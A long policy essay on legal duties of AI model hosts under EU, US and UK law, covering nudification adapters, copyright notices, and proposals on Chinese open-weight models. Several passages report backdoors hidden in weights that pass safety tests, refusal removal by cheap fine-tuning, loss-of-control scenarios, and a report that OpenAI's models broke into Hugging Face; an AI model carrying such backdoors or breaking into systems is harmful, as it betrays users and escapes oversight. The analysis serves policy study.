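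It is also unclear how much modification counts as "significant". Loading a small adapter into an image editor takes a few minutes and no training. If that does not count as significant, the publisher of a base model that is safe on its own might be responsible for what other people's adapters make it do. Otherwise, responsibility falls on whoever made the adapter instead.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €140,000, which may not deter a profitable undressing service much.

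The AI Act exempts most free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from its bans. This ban may still not cover a model on a hub, because it applies to AI systems. According to the Act's introduction, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. A Space has an interface, so it clearly qualifies as a system, but a bare adapter file may not.

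Placing a system on the market also means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer who gives away an adapter may not be acting commercially, and somebody who re-uploads a deleted system could argue that it was already on the market. The ban on use also has a gap, because it covers only "deployers", which excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. It would not apply to a pupil who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate. Separate criminal laws are supposed to cover much of that conduct. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise creating and publicly sharing such images where this is likely to cause serious harm.

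The hub is rarely the provider of a Space that somebody else built, so the ban mostly affects it indirectly. Because the ban makes some Spaces plainly illegal to offer, a report about one of them is more likely to give the hub knowledge of illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, can also require websites to remove content about a product that poses a serious risk, if nothing else would work.

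NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge enforcement, but the finding shows that the owners of these sites did not rush to comply.

### What American law requires

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Unlike the European immunity, it still protects a service that has received a complaint about the information. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL was not liable for false posts about a man even though he had repeatedly told the company about them. The immunity doesn't cover federal crimes, intellectual property or certain sex-trafficking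 claims.

A model that a user uploads to a hub probably counts as information from someone other than the hub. A victim could instead sue the hub for supplying a dangerous product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents used this argument to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed. It worked because Snap had designed the feature. A hub does not design its users' models, so the argument applies better to the hub's own search tools or its service for running Spaces than to the model files.

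Inference providers are more exposed to liability than model hubs. Section 230 does not protect anyone who helped create the content, and an inference provider's machines generate the image or text. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said they did not intend it to cover generative AI. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it does.

Copyright law is one of the exceptions, and under it a complaint can affect a host's liability. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host avoids damages for users' infringements if it registers an agent to receive complaints, promptly removes infringing material after a valid notice, and bans repeat infringers. A notice can target any file, including a model, but it is hard to determine whether a model infringes copyright.

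A copyright notice sent to a hub might claim that somebody copied the weights without permission, as Meta said about LLaMA. But American copyright requires a human author, and weights produced by automated training may not have one. A notice might also claim that the model contains copies of the works it was trained on. European courts have disagreed about this. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because they did not store the photographs. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Both were first-instance decisions about different models, but a hub that receives a notice has to guess which view its own courts will take.

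The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, websites that mainly carry users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. It probably covers Hugging Face, though a company could argue that a site for models and datasets isn't mainly the kind of forum Congress meant.

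The Act covers a model's outputs but not the model itself. If a page shows a fake nude of a real woman as a sample, she can have the picture removed within two days, but the Act doesn't require the host to remove the adapter that made it.

Federal law on child sexual abuse material may cover some models as well as images. Hosts must report apparent material to a national clearinghouse once they know of it, though they need not search for it. The law defines "visual depiction" to include stored data that can be converted into an image. Congress presumably had ordinary image files in mind, but a prosecutor could try to apply the phrase to a model trained to produce abuse images. That argument seems weak for a general image model, which needs a prompt and can produce almost anything.

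States have added their own laws. California changed its law in 2025 so that a company can be liable for supplying a service that keeps a deepfake pornography site running, if it continues more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does. A hub that runs an undressing Space might be covered. The hub would argue that Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, and a court would have to decide.

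### British offences aimed at the tools

The UK has gone furthest towards regulating the model itself. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in generating fake intimate images. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, which seems to cover adapter files. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The offence has been in force since 29 June 2026, and in October the Home Office published non-statutory guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

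The court asks whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the supplier offered the thing for this use, so the supplier's stated purpose is not decisive. Tags, sample images and links from undressing forums could all be evidence. The law probably does not cover a general image editor, but it would cover an adapter advertised with before-and-after pictures. A defendant can escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. A website operator could show that it filtered requests or checked consent, but someone who publishes weights for anyone to download would have much less to show.

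The Act protects hosts much as EU law does. A company that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was when the user provided it and promptly removed it on finding out. The exemption covers only the storage of information from users the company does not control, so an inference provider that chooses an undressing model and sells access to it is not exempt. Directors and managers who consented to the offence can also be guilty.

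A separate offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* deals with tools made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images and carries up to five years in prison. It has the same exemption for hosts. Unlike the offence on adult images, it also covers possession, so it would apply to someone who keeps such a model on a home computer and never uses a host, though police would still have to find the file.

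This offence was not yet in force anywhere in the UK in late August 2026, according to the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Making or possessing the images was already a crime, but for now the law has a stronger specific offence against tools that undress adults than against tools built to depict children. The delay may be related to arrangements for testing, since the government would not want to criminalise researchers who check whether a model can produce this material. The section has defences for people who did not know or suspect what they had, and for people who received the tool without asking and did not keep it for long, but neither would help a researcher who obtained one on purpose. The remaining defences are for criminal investigations and proceedings, the intelligence agencies, and work for Ofcom, the online safety regulator.

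Ofcom's powers come from the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires services that carry users' content to assess the risk of illegal content and take it down swiftly once they know of it. The Act's definition of content includes "data of any description", so a model whose supply is a crime may well count as content. The 2026 Act adds a duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours, with personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). Like its American counterpart, this duty concerns images. Only certain provisions started on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), so a host has to check the start date of each duty.

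### One complaint under three systems

Suppose a volunteer uploads an adapter to an American hub. The adapter makes clothed people look naked when it is loaded into an open image editor. The adapter's page shows a sample picture of a real woman. At noon on a Monday, she sends the hub a link to the page, along with forum posts suggesting that people mainly use the adapter to make nude images of women they know.

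Under EU law, the hub must acknowledge her report and decide on it without undue delay. The picture is easier to judge than the adapter, because it shows her and she says she did not consent. For the adapter, the hub must judge whether the illegality is obvious. The forum posts are useful evidence, but neither the EU ban nor the British offence depends on what most people do with a tool. The EU tests concern the tool's intended purpose, or its foreseeable results and safeguards. If the page advertises undressing, the hub should remove the adapter within days at most and give the uploader its reasons. If the hub keeps it, a court may first have to decide whether an adapter is an AI system.

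In the United States, the hub has until noon on Wednesday to remove the picture, provided her request meets the formal requirements. It has no general duty to remove the adapter, and Section 230 probably protects it if she sues. A copyright claim might work better. She owns the copyright in selfies she took, so if the uploader trained the adapter on them, she can send the hub a notice claiming that the adapter contains copies. The hub may well delete the file without checking whether she is right.

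British law puts the most pressure on the hub to remove the adapter. Once the hub knows what the file is, it must remove it promptly or lose its exemption from a criminal offence. The Act does not define when an allegation counts as knowledge, so a cautious hub would look at the page the same day. It is also uncertain whether a British court could convict an American company. The Act expressly covers acts abroad by UK nationals and companies, so prosecutors would have to argue that a foreign hub supplied the adapter in Britain when somebody there downloaded it.

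| | The adapter | The sample picture | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Remove expeditiously if clearly illegal, or lose immunity | Remove expeditiously, or lose immunity | Whether an adapter counts as an AI system |
| United States | No general duty to remove | Remove within 48 hours of a valid request | Whether product or copyright claims reach the file |
| United Kingdom | Remove promptly on knowing what it is, or risk prosecution | Remove within 48 hours, once that duty is in force | What counts as knowing, and whether the offence reaches a foreign hub |

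The case is much harder if the file is a general image editor with a neutral description. The woman's evidence might be just as strong, since people can also use a popular editor mainly to undress people in photos. American law still would not require the hub to remove it. A British court might accept that a reasonable person would see the file as an ordinary editing tool. The EU's second test could apply if the editor comes as a complete system without safeguards, but judging whether its safeguards are reasonable takes testing, and a hub can argue that a report must make the illegality obvious without such testing.

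A hub with one worldwide catalogue will often find it simplest to apply the strictest law everywhere, so it would probably delete the advertised adapter for all users. It can instead block a country, as Civitai did to the UK in July 2025, saying it could not afford to comply with the Online Safety Act. British users then needed a VPN to reach the site, and Ofcom had less influence over what Civitai offered to everyone else.

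## Proposals to put new duties on hosts

Existing law mostly requires hosts to act on complaints about particular pictures, songs or tools. It rarely sets duties for hosting capable language models that criminals might misuse or that a government distrusts because of where they came from. Since 2025, American officials, members of Congress and academics have proposed rules for both kinds of model. Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived the debate, so most proposals concern Chinese models, though a few would apply to any powerful model.

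### The draft order on hosting Chinese models

The most direct proposal was an executive order that the White House considered in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, it would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. These conditions would have applied regardless of a model's capabilities. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation killed the draft, and its text does not seem to be public.

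It is hard to see how a host could honestly have given the guarantee. A developer can train a backdoor into a model, which is a hidden behaviour triggered only by specific content in a prompt. According to War on the Rocks, backdoors are part of the weights, so security teams that don't know what to look for will seldom find them, and a compromised model can still pass leading safety tests. Hugging Face scans model files for malicious code, but that is a different and easier problem than detecting backdoors.

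Hosts could at least accept liability, but it would affect them unevenly. Suppose a cloud company earns $1 million a year from Kimi K3 and sees a 1% annual chance of a breach costing $200 million. Its expected loss is $2 million a year, so it would stop selling the model. A small provider with the same income but only $5 million in assets can't lose more than $5 million, so its expected loss is $50,000 and it would keep selling. These figures are invented, but they show how liability could drive out the hosts most able to pay for a breach and leave customers with those less able to. The government could require insurance, but insurers may not be willing to price the risk of a backdoor that nobody can detect.

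The order would also have had to define a host. It is unclear whether Airbnb, which runs Alibaba's Qwen models on rented American servers for its own customer support, would have counted as one. Hugging Face might have resisted liability for files that users upload by citing Section 230, which a president cannot override by executive order.

### What the Entity List and sanctions would forbid

After Kimi K3 came out, Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese firms that stole American technology through distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Sanctions would affect hosts quite differently from Entity List designations, though officials tend to mention the two together.

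The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what people may send to the foreign companies on it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department added Megaspeed and six other companies in November 2026 and required a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, with a presumption that officials would refuse. These restrictions don't ordinarily stop an American from downloading, storing or running something a listed company has already published.

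Axios reported that listing a Chinese lab would effectively cut off American access to its models. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* instead says that a listing would mainly affect exports, re-exports and transfers, which fits the law better. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and now calls itself Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025, yet Hugging Face still carries the company's models and used one of them to investigate a break-in on its own systems. A listing may lead cautious legal departments to avoid a company's models, but the government cannot count on that side effect.

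Sanctions would do more. If the Treasury put Moonshot on its main sanctions list, Americans could not pay it, take payment from it or provide it with services. AWS would have to end its revenue-sharing deal for Kimi K3, and Hugging Face would probably have to close Moonshot's account. Companies that break sanctions face civil fines of several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Deliberate violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. Export law carries similar penalties.

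It is less clear that sanctions could reach copies of K3 that other people have uploaded. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the usual basis for sanctions, does not let the president restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exception when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. No court seems to have decided whether weights qualify. If they do, sanctions could stop AWS from paying Moonshot but could not block free downloads of the model.

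Hosts may remove more than sanctions require. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. GitHub took down the service's code and suspended its developers' accounts. Five weeks later, the Treasury explained that Americans could lawfully copy and publish the code. If the government sanctioned Moonshot, a hub would have just as much reason to delete the company's models before finding out whether it had to.

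In the summer of 2025 Commerce also circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open models, though Axios gives few details. These powers would suit that purpose better than the Entity List because they let Commerce forbid Americans to buy, install or use a foreign product. Commerce used them in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software. These powers also rest on IEEPA, so a hub could raise the same objection about informational materials.

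### The House chairs' report

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It covered where the models came from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquired them (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The chairs compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models are worse in that they are much harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because somebody can download, alter and rename a model and build it into another product.

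One of the chairs' examples supports this. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so their accounts would not have shown which models they were using.

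The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

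These rules would mainly bind the organisations that use the models. A contractor that broke them could presumably lose its contract, and one that lied about its models could also owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Hosts would be affected indirectly. AWS would have to tell federal contractors which of its models they could use, and hubs would be a natural place to record a model's ancestry. A company trying to comply could then trace a model back to Moonshot, unless a dishonest uploader had left the record blank.

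The chairs also make an argument about misuse, for which their remedies are less suitable. They cite tests in which Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about as well as a closed American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The Zhipu model's safeguards were also weak. For about $4,400, testers reduced its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. A procurement ban would not affect criminals, because they do not need federal contracts.

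### Passing a test to enter the market

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to test all highly capable models, open or closed, before they enter the American market. In Just Security he proposes tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. A model that failed could not enter the market, and one that passed could be removed if later testing found a new danger. He suggests that the tester could be an industry body, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or an international agency, and thinks an international agency might be best.

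Under the proposal in MacCarthy (2026), *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, developers would have to pass a government risk review and hosts would have to enforce the result. MacCarthy argues that a ban could cover Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and would make a banned model about as unattractive to ordinary companies as other things sold on the dark web. He does not say what liability a host would face for ignoring the ban.

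This proposal has a better trigger than the draft order because the trigger depends on what a model can do. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyberattacks than other leading models, so it might well have passed the part on cyberattacks, while Zhipu's newest model might have failed. China could hardly object in principle, since it makes developers submit public AI services for review before launch, though its review is largely about political content.

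The tests would have to account for people removing a model's safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove them from closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can withdraw its fine-tuning service or block a customer, which the publisher of an open model can't do. A fair test of an open model would therefore also measure what it can do after somebody has removed its refusals. A very capable open model might fail that test however carefully its developer had trained it.

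MacCarthy also does not say whether derivatives would need their own tests. If each fine-tuned version did, testers could never keep up with a hub that holds more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. If derivatives inherited the original's result, someone could take an approved model, train it for cyberattacks and upload it as approved. A workable rule might let derivatives inherit a pass unless the hub had reason to suspect they would fail, but hubs would still have to notice the suspicious ones.

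### Rules on use, enforced through clouds and app stores

A government can also regulate the services people build with the weights, rather than the weights themselves. Delangue prefers this approach. The cloud company that runs an undressing service and the app store that distributes it are easier to find than everyone who has copied the underlying model.

The law against TikTok is the best-known American example. In 2024 Congress made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute or maintain the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The penalty was up to $5,000 for each American user who gained access as a result. With about 170 million users, that could have reached $850 billion. Apple and Google removed the app in January 2025 but restored it the next month, after the Trump administration assured them that it would not enforce the law. Whether the companies kept the app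 out of their stores depended on the government's willingness to enforce the law.

App stores are less useful for controlling open models. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google because it sent Germans' personal data to China. Even if both had removed the app, a German company could have run DeepSeek's published weights on a European cloud without sending data to China. Removing an app can therefore address complaints about a service, such as how it handles data or what pictures it makes, but it does little to stop people from using the model's abilities. Many services also work in a web browser, without an app store.

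### Measures aimed at developers

Other proposals leave hosts out. Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Developers would also have to report incidents and keep forensic records, according to Stan's *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (2026).

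*AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. This power suits a closed model. With the open-weight Kimi K3, Moonshot could switch off its own service, but not the copies at Fireworks, AWS or a customer's data centre. An equivalent power over open weights would have to bind every provider that runs the model, and it would still miss self-hosted copies.

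Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for tighter controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety testing of all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), he describes open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". His testing proposal is close to MacCarthy's, but MacCarthy says explicitly that hosts would have to refuse models that fail the tests.

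Under the White House's testing framework, developers can voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework explicitly says that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. The government has not published the seven-page text and withheld it when a nonprofit sued for the records. The June 2026 executive order behind the programme rules out using it to create mandatory licensing.

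| Proposal | Who has the duty | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order of 2025 | Hosts | Hosting a Chinese model | Liability for breaches |
| Entity List | Suppliers of the listed company | Sending it controlled items | Fines or prison |
| Sanctions | All Americans, including hosts | Dealing with the listed company | Fines or prison |
| House chairs' ban | Agencies, contractors, infrastructure operators | Using a Chinese model in restricted work | Probably loss of contracts, for contractors |
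| MacCarthy's plan | Developers, with hosts enforcing | A capable model that is untested or fails | No access to the US market |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers | Loss of control | Government can order a shutdown |
| Amodei's testing proposal | Developers | A sufficiently powerful model | Not specified |
| White House framework | Developers who volunteer | Before release of a closed model | None in law |

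### What the government has adopted

By early December 2026, the US government had adopted none of the proposed duties on hosts. The House chairs' recommendations are not law, and MacCarthy's plan has no official backing. In July, American companies could still legally use Chinese models, CNBC reported in a story quoted by Slashdot, although some government departments had banned internal use of DeepSeek and other Chinese models.

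The administration has been more cautious about China than its threats suggest. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but officials held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Moonshot does not appear to have been sanctioned or listed either. The November listing of Megaspeed concerned chips, not published models.

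In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models. It recommends ways to reduce distillation but does not require hosts to drop the six companies' models. AWS added Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Bedrock later that month.

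November's remote-access rule is binding, but it concerns who rents chips, not which models they run. The Kill Switch Act is still a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

China may restrict the supply of Chinese models first. In October it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). It is unclear whether the list would cover published weights. If it did, American hosts would have fewer new models from China to carry, whatever Washington decided.

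### The letters of July 2026

American companies quickly organised against a possible ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July the new Little Tech Association sent the administration letters from nearly 200 startups. The signatories, who included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, warned that a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked for targeted safeguards instead (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

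Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other organisations published a second letter two days later. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories by 28 July, including OpenAI and Google, and Just Security later reported 179, including Amazon. The signatories argued that open weights increase competition, free customers from dependence on a single supplier and give defenders tools like those attackers already have. They asked the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluations, and address unlawful distillation through specific rules. They also accepted "proportionate safeguards", which leaves room for some duties on hosts.

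Many of the signatories would lose money from a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft sells access to them, Meta and Mistral publish them, and investors such as Y Combinator back startups that want cheap AI. Closed-model developers have the opposite interest. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies proposed banning open models. Sacks, himself a technology investor, wrote that these labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". However, OpenAI also signed, and Anthropic, which did not, says it has never advocated a ban.

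Nearly everyone in the debate has a stake, so their claims are worth checking. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash told the House committees it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one, which was part of a larger system, could take six months. This suggests that switching is manageable for a large company with good engineers. It doesn't disprove the startups' warning, which was mainly about price. The House chairs themselves found that American developers had no open model to match the Chinese ones on price and performance. The best American open model was tenth in the ranking they used, behind six Chinese ones.

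### The argument for regulating hosts

Supporters of host duties seldom set out their whole argument. It needs four premises:

1. A few hosts carry most of the activity that the government wants to stop.
2. Those hosts can recognise it.
3. Users whom they refuse will not simply go elsewhere.
4. The harm avoided is greater than the cost.

The premises are more plausible when a government wants to keep Chinese models out of American businesses than when it wants to prevent cyberattacks, because most businesses obey the law and cyberattackers don't.

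### Do a few hosts matter?

MacCarthy claims that people who wanted a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a large American cloud. The claim is too strong because foreign hosts offer many of the same models and some people can run their own copies.

MacCarthy recognises that offshore hosts are the main gap and wants the United States and China to close it together. The two governments already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scams, and he thinks they could do the same for narrow, technical risks such as biological weapons. China has reasons to worry about criminals using its models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) doubts that the Chinese government will long tolerate increasingly powerful models with easily removed safeguards. But China would be restricting its own companies' products, and it is unlikely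 to do that just because they failed an American agency's tests.

Foreign hubs matter less for ordinary business use, because a company like Airbnb is not going to move its customer support to an illegal copy of Qwen on a Chinese server. A few American clouds and Hugging Face probably cover much of this use, though a company that keeps downloaded weights on its own machines would be harder to find. Congress could ban the use itself, which would apply to that company too, but regulators would then have to inspect thousands of users instead of a few hosts.

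### Can hosts recognise the target?

Hugging Face can easily identify the official Kimi K3 page, but not every altered copy. If a host faces heavy penalties for missing a copy but none for deleting a lawful model, it will delete any model it has doubts about.

The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles rule that made booksellers criminally liable for obscene books even if they did not know their contents. The court reasoned that booksellers would sell only books they had inspected, which would keep lawful books from the public too. A law that made a hub liable for dangers it did not know about in 3 million models would invite the same challenge.

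Courts would first have to decide whether weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. People cannot read weights in the same way. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) another appeals court allowed a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. A government could use similar reasoning to defend a rule against models that score above a threshold on cyberattack tests. A rule against Chinese models because of the political views in their output would be much easier to challenge.

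The TikTok precedent gives the government only limited help, because the Supreme Court upheld that law in 2025 largely over the personal data China could collect from American users. The House chairs accept that running a Chinese model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China, so the government would need another justification. It also could not avoid the problem through informal pressure, because the court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing someone else's speech.

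These problems would be smaller if the government, rather than the host, decided which models are dangerous. It could test a model, publish its name and file hashes, and require hosts to remove exact copies and any derivatives they know about. This rule would miss disguised versions, but hosts wouldn't have to guess which models it covered. In June, the think tank CNAS (2026) proposed a first step, asking the Commerce Department to publish national security assessments of advanced Chinese systems within 72 hours of release. That would have been too late to prevent seven providers from offering Kimi K3 on its first day, but they could still have stopped selling it on the fourth.

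### Will users go elsewhere?

Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative moves users to foreign providers and private machines, where nobody can audit what they do. The government could then see less of this use without reducing the risk much. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

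Most of Gomes's other evidence is about chips, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia hardware. If people will smuggle chips, they will certainly copy files, which is far easier. But the example also shows that a ban can impose a cost, since nobody would pay smugglers for something they could easily buy. MacCarthy makes a similar point using gun control and copyright laws. Determined offenders can still break these laws, but governments find them worthwhile.

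MacCarthy's comparison works best for businesses, which find it harder than criminals to change providers and cannot get reliable service from underground ones. Re-uploads after earlier removals suggest that moving is easy for organised groups and harder for casual users. Gomes proposes building checks into chips so that others can verify what software a machine is running. These checks could eventually work even when a model moves to a small host, but replacing the chips already in use would take years.

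### Is the harm avoided greater than the cost?

A duty on hosts reduces harm only if people could not have caused the same harm without the hosted model. A 2023 policy brief led by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani uses the term "marginal risk" for the danger an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models and other technology such as web search. The brief found limited evidence of marginal risk, and in July 2024 a US government review recommended monitoring instead of restrictions. Both came before open models that could carry out long cyberattacks, so their evidence is out of date, but marginal risk is still the right thing to assess.

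A rough calculation shows how much depends on the third premise. Suppose a duty costs hosts and their customers $500 million a year, and a serious cyberattack costs $5 billion. If the duty stopped every attack that used an open model, it would break even by preventing one every ten years. If nine out of ten attackers avoided the duty by using another host or their own machines, there would have to be one attempted attack a year for it to break even. These figures are also invented, and nobody has published good estimates of the real ones.

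The House chairs cite a recent case in which an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. An American host could have prevented this only if the attacker depended on one, which an attacker with a private copy of the model or access to DeepSeek's own service would not have.

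These restrictions would also hinder defenders. Uren opposes an outright ban partly because Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 after its break-in. The House chairs' waivers might help a federal agency that plans ahead, but a company under attack over a weekend can't wait for one. Legislators could exempt approved security teams in advance, though someone would have to check the applicants.

New duties on hosts would also disadvantage poorer countries. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. Elsewhere, organisations can download a small open model and run it on ordinary servers, but they can't train a comparable one. If Hugging Face removed a model worldwide to satisfy American law, a Brazilian public agency could lose its usual source for the model despite having had no say in the law.

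Duties on hosts could also make large companies more powerful. Amazon can afford lawyers, testers and insurance, while a provider with ten employees may stop offering open models. Customers would then have fewer providers to choose from, and closed-model developers would face less competition. The usual remedy is to exempt small companies, as European law does for some duties on platforms, but this would weaken the rule because a single exempt provider could serve customers whom all the larger ones had refused.

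A small duty would be better. A small provider could check a published list of banned models in little time and without testing anything. Even Amazon could not guarantee the security of every model, as the draft order would have required.
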